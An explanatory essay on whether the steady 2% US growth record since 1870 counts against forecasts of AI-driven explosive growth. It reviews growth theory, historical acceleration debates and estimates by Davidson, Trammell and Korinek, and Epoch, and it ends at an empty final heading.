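# Does a century of steady 2% growth count against AI-driven explosive growth?

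## What is the 2% record, and why has growth been so steady?

Economists usually measure living standards by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of what a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. In the United States this figure has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Economists disagree about whether that record counts against forecasts of much faster growth from artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that growth will probably stay near 2% because it did so through every earlier technology. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly push the growth of world output above 30% a year by 2100, a pace he calls explosive. He accepts the 2% record but disputes that its causes will last.

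### The record

The United States represents the "frontier", the richest and most technically advanced economies. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have already invented, so their growth rates reveal less about the pace of new technology. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2015) estimates that US income per person rose nearly 17-fold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up is a doubling, constant percentage growth makes a straight line, and the US series stays close to one. A line fitted only to 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 differs from actual income that year by about 5%.

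The Great Depression is the main exception. Income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its previous peak, and a decade later the economy was back to sustained growth.

US growth has varied more than the long-run average suggests. Jones reports 1.76% a year for 1870–1929 and 2.23% for 1929–2007. Within the later period, growth ran at 2.50% from 1950 to 1973, 1.82% from 1973 to 1995, and 2.55% from 1995 to 2001 before dropping to 1.72%. Davidson notes that the trend is less striking for England and for Western Europe as a whole. For Western Europe and the United States taken together, Jones reports 1.24% a year between 1820 and 1900 and 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. Some of the famous regularity therefore comes from choosing the United States, though all of these rates are far below 30%.

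The economist Nicholas Kaldor had noticed the pattern by 1957, in US and British data reaching back to the mid-19th century. Two of his observations, now called the Kaldor facts, matter most here: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over long periods, and wages take a roughly constant share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that much of growth theory has since used frameworks that satisfy these facts. They add that near-constant growth describes certain countries in a certain period and is "not a fact of nature". Because economists built the standard models to reproduce steady growth, those models are not separate evidence that it will continue.

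The 2% and the 30% also measure different things. World output grows by about 3% a year, because it includes population growth and the catching-up of poorer countries as well as growth at the frontier. Explosive growth in Davidson's sense is ten times that 3%. The gap looks larger once the rates compound:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
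| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

### The argument from past technologies

The best case for extrapolating 2% growth is that the long-run rate apparently did not change as major new technologies arrived. Jones (2026) makes this case in full in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist (2026) reproduces, he starts in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was beginning his experiments with electric light. Fifty years later, electricity had transformed factories and cities. The internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet came too. Many of these were general-purpose technologies, meaning that their effects spread through the whole economy. Some even automated part of the work of research, through better instruments, and hopes for AI often depend on automating research.

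In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. On that reading, an economy grows at 2% a year when it keeps finding things as important as electricity, and AI would be the next of these, keeping growth at 2% for a few more decades.

Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, but he expects tasks that resist automation to slow the process. In his simulations with Christopher Tonetti, growth eventually explodes, but the acceleration is gradual.

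The argument from past technologies rests on only a handful of cases that overlap in time, and in every one people kept doing most of the work that the new machines could not do. It seems to be good evidence about technologies of that kind, but weaker evidence about a technology that could do nearly all the work, if one arrives. There is also no comparison economy that went without electricity. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1%, then electricity did raise growth, but the effect isn't visible in the steady 2% trend.

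To get further one needs an account of why the line was straight.

### Machines, workers and technology

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common version is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, here expressed as how much each worker can do. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1.

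If α is one third, doubling the machines while workers and technology stay fixed raises output by only 26%. Doubling them again takes twice as many new machines and adds another 26%. Returns diminish because workers eventually have as many machines as they can use, and another adds very little. People save part of output and invest it in machines, so more output leads to more machines, but each round of investment raises output by less than the last. In this model, investment alone cannot keep income per person growing.

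Davidson calls an input *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, unlike land. Labour was accumulable while extra food led to more people, but on his account this ended around 1880, when births fell as incomes rose.

Technology differs from machines and workers because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one factory can use a design without making it less available to others. Doubling the factories and workers doubles output even with no new ideas, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. Technology can therefore sustain growth where machines cannot, and in this kind of model, income per person grows in the long run at the same rate as A. Many of the models economists use for forecasts to 2100 assume that A rises at a constant rate, which reproduces the 2% growth but doesn't explain it.

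### Why steady growth needs ever more research

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones developed in the 1990s, offers an explanation. It treats technology as the product of research and allows for research to get harder. The central equation is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. λ is 1 if researchers don't duplicate each other's work and below 1 if they do. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 3, a given number of researchers can produce about 3% less growth after each 1% rise in technology.

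The steady rate follows in one step. For the left side to stay constant, the right side must too. If research effort grows at rate n, then R^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. They cancel when

growth rate of A = λn/β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows 1.33% a year if research effort grows 4% a year, and 0.33% if research effort grows 1%. If the research workforce stays constant, however large it is, technology growth fades towards zero.

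The theory is an attractive explanation for steady growth because the balance corrects itself. When technology improves faster than the steady rate, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows again. How long this takes depends heavily on β. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) calculated that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a steady rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2.

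The main evidence for a positive β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares productivity growth with the research effort behind it. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined). They measured effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. In the 2017 working-paper version, they found that effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If β were zero, productivity growth should also have risen about 23-fold, but it fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, fell by a factor of 41. That is a halving about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often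 to keep growth constant.

The same held for narrower cases. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Results for crop yields, medical research and individual firms were mostly similar, though one measure for cotton was not.

β is a ratio of two percentages, and it is easy to misread. Across the economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while total factor productivity rose by about 1.5% a year, which gives a β of 3.4 in the working paper; Jones's later review says about 3. For chips the fall was steeper, 6.8% a year, but chip density was growing 35% a year, so β is only 0.2. Chips are a field where ideas get harder slowly and where companies have poured in researchers anyway. For corn the estimates run from 4.5 to 7.2. One number for the whole economy covers a very wide spread.

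Bloom and colleagues define an "idea" as a fixed *percentage* improvement in productivity, and they concede that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction by linking patents to census records for all US firms with employees. They found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, and that the relationship between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth did not weaken. But the part of firms' growth that their own patents did not account for declined.

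Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter. But if they are right, β partly reflects things other than the difficulty of discovery, such as regulation, market structure or a weaker spread of ideas between firms. Both papers start from the fact that research effort rose severalfold and growth did not. The dispute matters for forecasting because, if a constraint on growth lies outside research, adding researchers would not necessarily ease it.

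### Where the 2% came from

Semi-endogenous theory ties long-run growth to population growth, because the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population in the long run. But in Jones's 2021 accounting for the United States since the 1950s, population growth accounts for only about a sixth of the 2%.

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot rise for ever |
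| --- | --- | --- |
| More schooling | 0.5 | Lifetimes are finite |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | At best, no misallocation remains |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can continue only while population grows |

Schooling rose by slightly under a year per decade through the 20th century but has already levelled off among recent cohorts. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to about 62% as women took jobs. The figure for better use of talent comes mainly from estimates of how much the US economy gained as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

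Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the last three rows are uncertain. He tentatively assigns 0.3 points to misallocation. He then splits the remaining 1.0 point between research share and population by assuming that each 1% of extra research effort eventually raises income by a third of 1%. Different assumptions would change that split but would hardly affect the main finding, that most of the growth came from one-off shifts that happened to last for decades.

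This theory therefore predicts a slowdown rather than permanent 2% growth. If every row but the last stopped contributing and the labour force kept growing 1% a year, growth would fall to about 0.3% a year on Jones's figures, and incomes would take about two centuries to double. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, which would lower the rate further. Jones names forces that could raise growth: talented people in China and India who previously had no chance to do research, more women among inventors, and machines that take over research. The idea equation allows for the last of these because R does not have to consist of people.

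Economists who explain the record this way therefore have little reason to expect growth to stay at 2%. That rate was the sum of several temporary trends and one lasting one, and nothing in the theory implies that the next set of trends will add up to the same number.

### Is there a model in which 2% lasts?

Theorists have looked for an explanation for steady growth for decades, and have mostly run into the knife-edge problem, in which constant growth requires a parameter to take one exact value. Paul Romer's 1990 model in effect sets β to exactly zero, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If β is slightly above zero, growth fades unless research effort keeps rising, and if it is slightly below, growth speeds up without limit. Nothing in the model explains why β should be zero. Davidson cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of models needs some condition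 of this sort to produce constant growth.

Semi-endogenous theory also relies on constant percentage growth, in this case of population. Jones replies that this assumption is natural for population alone, because cells, bacteria and people reproduce in proportion to their number. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the assumption is unlikely to hold in the 21st century, because population growth is expected to slow.

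In *Robust endogenous growth*, Peretto (2018) presents a model that yields constant growth over a range of parameter values, even though returns to research are increasing, which would ordinarily make growth accelerate. The entry of new firms prevents this acceleration. When research becomes more rewarding, more firms enter, each gets a smaller share of the market, and research effort is spread across more firms. Entry continues until the return on research within each firm is constant again. If something like this happens in real economies, the 2% record is a sign of a stabilising force, and that would be the best theoretical reason to expect growth to stay steady despite AI.

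Davidson finds some of the model's implications hard to believe. The number of firms has to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. And if a government banned new firms, output in the model would reach infinity in finite time. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues also fits poorly, because models in this family generally need research productivity to hold steady within a product line or a firm, and in their data it usually falls. In the model's favour, Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, estimated a later version on a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and found increasing returns to firms' knowledge across the economy, the condition under which the entry of new firms would be needed to stabilise growth. The steady rate in their version still depends on policy, so even here growth is not fixed at 2%.

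Davidson took Peretto's model as a slight reason to expect constant growth, and thought there was about a 75% chance that population growth was the ultimate explanation of the recent record. The difficulty of finding any convincing model of permanent steady growth also made him think it more likely that the past 150 years were a temporary phase. They might fall between an earlier acceleration and a coming slowdown, or they might be a pause in an acceleration that began long before 1870.

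## Was growth speeding up before 1900, and did falling birth rates stop it?

Whether 2% growth is a pause depends on what came before it. Davidson compares the steady growth of US incomes with the estimates of total world output since 10,000 BCE that David Roodman (2020) used in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In those estimates, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth only decades away. Growth whose percentage rate rises over time is called super-exponential.

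Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth of world output was mostly growth of population. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year. Growth in income per person also sped up in the leading countries, but much later. Davidson looked at graphs for the United States, England and France and found clear acceleration in data from 1700 onwards, some in data from 1800 onwards, and very little in data from about 1900 onwards.

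### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration. Every person has some chance of hitting on a useful idea, such as a better plough, so a larger population produces more ideas. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once, so one discovery can raise everybody's harvest. When people live close to subsistence, the extra food leads to more surviving children, and the population grows until income per person is back where it started. The larger population then produces ideas faster.

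In the simplest version, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose 100 million people grow at 0.1% a year, and the rate rises in step with their number:

| Population | Growth rate at that size | Years until it doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 500 |
| 200 million | 0.2% | 250 |
| 400 million | 0.4% | 125 |
| 800 million | 0.8% | 62.5 |

At a constant 0.1%, every doubling would take 693 years. Here the first takes 500 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Because 500 + 250 + 125 + … never exceeds 1,000, the formula gives an infinite population after 1,000 years. Growth that speeds up with size in this way is called hyperbolic, and the date at which the formula reaches infinity is called a growth singularity. A real population can't become infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then.

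Roodman recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this sort to world population and, evidently as a joke, announced that population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has already passed. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

Kremer tested his theory on five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago and so could not borrow each other's ideas: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. He ranked them by population in 10,000 BCE and by technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched exactly. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But ranking them by land area gives the same order, and a larger landmass can have advantages besides a larger population. Davidson notes that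 Eurasia seems to have had a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might by itself explain why farming came so much later to Australia. The result is therefore consistent with Kremer's mechanism but doesn't show that population was the cause.

### Fitting a curve to 12,000 years

Roodman turned the idea into a statistical model in which the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output, with random shocks added so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. He fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for such a simple model. When run forward from 2019, the model reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The median date for the first year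 of growth above 30% is 2043.

The model fits worse when each point is predicted from earlier data alone. Roodman fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the earlier surge. He concluded that the 19th century broke with the past. Since 1990, output has instead grown more slowly and steadily than the model predicts. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than twice the actual trend.

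The model's misses are more striking at the frontier. When Roodman fitted it to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below its median prediction. Davidson's variant, which ties future growth more closely to the current rate, moves the median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2082. Its 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, so the past trend does little to narrow down the date once the model has to start from today's growth.

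### A few large jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson interpreted a similar record as a series of jumps, in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate for a long time and then moves to a much faster one. In his preferred version, revised in 2000, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years once the transition to it is complete. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry makes it a further 140 times faster or so.

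If the next jump is of similar size, the economy would double every one to three weeks, and Hanson thought the change likely within a century. That would be far faster than Davidson's 30% a year. But the forecast extrapolates from two jumps in output and one earlier jump that Hanson measured against the growth of animal brains. Hanson also inferred the industrial rate, a doubling every 6.3 years. That means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Hanson's curve fits the data more closely than the best-fitting hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, but it has more adjustable parameters.

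### How good are the ancient data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubts that anyone can tell a smooth acceleration from a jump with figures this poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. In a regression on population up to 1700, he let the growth rate vary with population raised to some power. The confidence interval for that power ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth, but not one, the value Kremer's simplest model needs.

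He found that a single rise in growth, spread over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration. He also doubts that invention drove most growth before then, because farmers were clearing new land, accumulating draft animals and spreading existing crops. Part of the population surge after 1500 probably came from potatoes and maize arriving from the Americas, which could happen only once.

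In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of what Garfinkel said about the ancient data and showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the figure for 1 CE. If the world grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate would mean 13,000-fold growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But the figure for 1 CE could easily be wrong. If the world only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is much more believable, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 largely disappears.

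Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration. He argued that it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate modes, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like this, and that even the later figures are guesses for much of the world. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population could differ by up to 15%. Davidson gives the feedback from people to ideas an important role, but in a shorter post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

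The poor data have little effect on the date of Roodman's singularity. When he moved all the figures to the tops and bottoms of their uncertainty ranges, the median date for explosive growth changed by less than five years. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, so any smooth curve that joins the two has to accelerate. But we can't tell from the data whether a smooth curve is the right way to describe growth.

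If Kremer's feedback did drive growth, growth should have kept accelerating for as long as more output meant more people, so something must have interrupted that feedback around 1900. If Hanson is right, we should expect steady growth between jumps, and 150 years of it is only weak evidence about whether another jump is coming. If the growth rate rose only once, as Garfinkel thinks possible, there is no trend towards explosive growth to extrapolate, and the case for explosive growth has to rest on what AI can do. Even so, Davidson argues that anyone who rules out another rise has to explain why growth could speed up before but cannot again. Christiano's own reading of history was "maybe, maybe not", and the evidence does not seem to support a much firmer conclusion.

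### When more output stopped meaning more people

Davidson attributes the interruption to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates after about 1880. More output now makes people richer and better educated, but it no longer leads them to have more children. The population kept growing, so the number of researchers could grow too, but a larger economy no longer made that growth faster.

The idea equation from semi-endogenous theory shows when the feedback is strong enough for growth to accelerate. Write output as

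Y = A × X^(1−s)

where A is technology, now measured by its effect on output as a whole, and X stands for the accumulable inputs, which before 1880 included people as well as machines. The fixed-input share, s, is the share of production due to everything else, such as land. Since the fixed inputs do not change, the formula can leave them out.

In the long run people and machines grow in proportion to output, so Y can take the place of X. That makes Y proportional to A × Y^(1−s), and dividing both sides by Y^(1−s) leaves

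A proportional to Y^s

Research effort R is also proportional to output. Putting both results into the idea equation, where the growth rate of A is θ × R^λ × A^(−β), gives

growth rate of A proportional to Y^λ × Y^(−βs) = Y^(λ−βs)

Output grows 1/s times as fast as A, so it follows the same pattern. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if

λ > βs

The left side reflects the extra research a larger economy does, and the right side reflects how much harder ideas are to find by the time the economy reaches that size. When s is small, a slight improvement in technology supports a large increase in people and machines, so research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

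In a farming economy where only land is fixed, s might be about 0.3. Kremer's high-end estimate was one third, based on what sharecroppers paid landowners. Once births stop responding to output, labour counts as fixed too. If machines account for 35% of production, s is then 0.65. The table shows λ − βs with λ = 1 for several values of β, the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates where the result is positive.

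| β | Only land fixed (s = 0.3) | Land and labour fixed (s = 0.65) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.95 |
| 3.4 | −0.02 | −1.21 |

If the result is negative, feedback from output cannot keep growth going alone, and growth settles at the rate population growth can support. On these values, falling births would have ended the acceleration only if β is between about 1.5 and 3.3. If β is lower, growth would have kept accelerating despite the fall in births, and if it is higher, growth would not have been accelerating in the first place.

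Davidson takes β to be 3.1, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues, so s has to be below 0.32, which is almost exactly Kremer's high-end figure for land. Roodman reran the same data with output as the research input, as in the derivation here, and got a β of about 4, which lowers the limit on s to 0.25. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

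A model that passes the test only narrowly also accelerates too little to match the historical record. In Roodman's figures, world output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019. With β at 3 and s at 0.3, growth is proportional to Y^0.1, so that expansion would have made growth only about three times faster. In the same figures, growth became at least a hundred times faster. If Kremer's feedback produced that acceleration, ideas cannot have been getting harder to find as quickly as in the 20th century, unless land mattered much less than these values assume.

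### Did research get harder instead?

This suggests that growth may instead have stopped accelerating because the returns to research fell more steeply after 1900. The available estimates seem to fit this explanation. Jones found that a β of 0.5 best matched the last 10,000 years, compared with about 3 for the 20th-century United States.

Davidson considers this possibility but thinks it is probably not the main cause. He argues that even with the steep 20th-century returns, growth would have kept accelerating if births had continued to follow output. The margins above make that doubtful for a farming economy, but land is a smaller part of an industrial one. In one of his examples, s is only 0.1, so growth accelerates for any β below 10. This part of his reply seems fairly strong.

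He also argues that falling births would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed easier. That depends on whether research effort grows with population or with output. In the models of Jones and Kremer that include the demographic transition, people do the research, so research effort grows only as fast as the population and growth becomes steady for any β above zero. In Roodman's model, research effort grows with output, so a richer economy does more research even if its population does not respond. If population does not respond and machines account for 40% of production, the acceleration stops only if β is above about 1.7. Roodman's fit to all the data since 10,000 BCE gives a β of 0.8, while a fit to the data since 1000 CE gives 2.3.

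Davidson replies that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against the lower figure for the modern economy. But if β was 0.8 for most of history and is above 1.7 now, research has become harder, as the rival explanation holds. He suggests the lower figure may partly reflect one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business, which would make ideas look easier to find than they were.

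The fall in births is better documented than the rise in β, and it came at about the time growth stopped accelerating. The evidence that β rose comes from fitting models to the same ancient figures that Garfinkel found unreliable. Still, both changes could have happened, and Davidson thinks it reasonable to be uncertain about why the acceleration ended. If falling births were the main cause, the 2% record comes from an economy whose workforce does not expand when output does, and it is much weaker evidence about an economy with AI labour, which investment can multiply. If research became much harder, the record also suggests that extra researchers, human or artificial, will achieve less than they once would have.

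## If AI could do all human work, would growth accelerate again?

To explain how AI might restart the acceleration, Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs, so anyone can buy more labour. More ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and the AI systems come up with more ideas. He thinks the same loop ran until about 1880, with extra people in place of AI systems.

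The condition for accelerating growth is still λ > βs, or λ/β > s, and Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about a third. If AI can do all the work, only land and similar inputs stay fixed, so s falls from about 0.65 to perhaps 0.1. Growth then accelerates even if ideas keep getting harder to find as quickly as they did in the 20th century.

### Machines that build machines

Some of the speed-up would need no new ideas at all. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, the returns to adding machines would no longer diminish. In that case, as Trammell and Korinek show, growth depends on how fast machines can reproduce themselves:

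growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

Suppose people save 25% of output, $100 of machines produces $60 of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Without any improvement in technology, growth is then 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 10% a year. If the same machines produced $140 a year, growth would be 30%. Whether growth is merely fast or explosive therefore depends heavily on how much it costs to build a machine that can do a worker's job.

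Research adds to this by raising the output of each machine. If output per machine improves by 2% a year, growth in the example rises from 10% to 17% after 20 years and 28% after 40. If AI also does the research, improvements come faster as the economy grows, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

Land holds this back a little. With s at 0.1 and technology frozen, a thousandfold increase in machines would halve the output of each one, and growth in the example would fall from 10% to 2.5%. Building machines alone would therefore give a long burst of growth that eventually fades. If technology improves at a constant rate, Trammell and Korinek find that output growth settles at that rate divided by s. With technology improving by 1% a year, output would grow about 1.5% a year with s at 0.65, 10% with s at 0.1 and 20% with s at 0.05. They put the share of natural resources below 5%. On these figures,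 full automation could raise growth about tenfold without any speed-up in research, but growth would keep rising only if research sped up too.

### Davidson's odds

In 2021 Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of more than 10%.

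Davidson based the first number on a wide range of estimates. His own method, based on earlier technological developments, gave about a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2080, while his colleague Ajeya Cotra's gave about 70%. A survey of AI researchers gave about 30% or 60%, depending on the wording of the question. By September 2025, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, which Trammell and Korinek cite, was that AI able to do any intellectual task would arrive in 2033. That forecast doesn't cover robots that can do every physical job, but it still makes 30% by 2100 look low. If AI that could do all human work were certain to arrive, Davidson's second number would put the overall chance above a third.

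That second number is harder to update. Davidson gave less than even odds that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, and said he had spent very little time on the question. His more recent work focuses on the conditions for an explosion. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research institute where he now works, gives separate odds for three feedback loops. It puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50%, with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are for progress in AI, not growth in world output, which also depends on how widely people use AI.

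### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. If machines could replace workers in production alone, growth would rise dramatically and the share of income going to wages would fall towards zero, so neither Kaldor fact would hold. Automating research alone is less certain to do this, because people would still have to make the goods.

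The same condition, λ/β > s, shows why. If production cannot expand without more workers, adding machines alone does not raise output, and s is effectively 1.

| What AI can do | λ/β needed for accelerating growth |
| --- | --- |
| All work, with only land and similar inputs fixed | above 0.1 |
| Research only, where extra machines still raise output somewhat | above 0.65 |
| Research only, where production is limited by the number of workers | above 1 |

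If λ/β is a third, only full automation is enough. If the population then grew 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

AI could still have a large temporary effect. Joseph Carlsmith estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of chips doubles every ten months. Research effort could therefore multiply several times before a shortage of workers held it back, and it might produce robots that automate production.

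The ratio also varies between fields. Trammell and Korinek put it above 1 for AI software and at about 5 for computer chips, assuming that progress in chips doesn't depend on discoveries elsewhere. They therefore don't rule out that automating research alone would be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds these differences into a model in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes in this model if two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. One loop runs between fields of research, and the other runs through output, which pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a growth singularity within six years.

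Korinek co-wrote both papers, but their results differ because they make different assumptions. The more pessimistic case uses the average returns to research across the whole economy and assumes that production always requires people. The simulation uses separate, much higher returns to research for software and chips, and assumes that AI does a little of the work in the rest of the economy. It also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so enough AI labour in some tasks can always make up for slow progress in others.

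The result depends heavily on that last assumption. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would meet their condition, but acknowledge that the assumption rules out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, each extra AI worker would add less than the one before unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also say that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. The six-year figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how fast the loops could run under favourable assumptions. If AI could replace people completely, the assumption would matter much less, since no human tasks would be left to hold up the rest.

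### How much could an AI worker cost?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviews the arguments. It defines explosive growth as world output more than 30% above its previous peak year, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count. The first argument is Davidson's feedback loop. Another is that automation could raise output so much in a short time that growth would be explosive for a while, even if it later returned to normal. For example, a hundredfold increase over about 18 years would mean average growth of 30% a year.

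Their remaining argument depends on the cost of building AI workers. They calculate that, with technology frozen and 20% of output saved, growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs less than about $15,000. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, the necessary computing power cost almost exactly that much at 2023 hardware prices. If it takes 10^16, which is also a plausible estimate, the cost is $150,000, and people would have to save all their income for growth to reach 30%. Prices were halving about every 2.5 years, and at that rate the cost would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

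The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would require a saving rate of more than 80%. They expect mass production to lower the price, but on the 2023 figures the argument is much stronger for office work than for physical work such as plumbing.

They then consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to block explosive growth:

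| Objection | Likelihood of blocking it | Main reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Unlikely | It would need lasting worldwide coordination |
| Shortages of land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Output has room to grow about 100-fold |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | The last tasks automated bring the biggest gains |
| AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend | Unlikely | It would have to keep AI out of a large share of tasks |
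| Official statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors were small, and agencies can adapt |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers raise output without new ideas |
| A preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | It covers too little of the economy |
| Earlier technologies that didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them made labour accumulable |
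| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | They are still very far away |

Growth stayed near 2% through a century of new technologies, which is a reason to doubt that another one would make it explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this argument for almost any invention except AI, and they wouldn't expect even cheap nuclear fusion to cause explosive growth. They treat AI differently because labour is the one major input that investment cannot currently increase. This seems a good reason, provided that AI can replace workers.

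If each of the nine obstacles had an independent 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one would block it would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the obstacles are connected. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help with most of them at once, and the large gains will give governments more reason to allow its use.

They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do nearly everything, and think any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. They also give about even odds without assuming that such AI arrives, and the two figures are consistent only if its arrival is very likely. Epoch later built a model of AI automation called GATE (2025). Trammell and Korinek cite it as one of two partly speculative models in which research could be almost fully automated within several years, followed by rapid growth.

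### What would still take time

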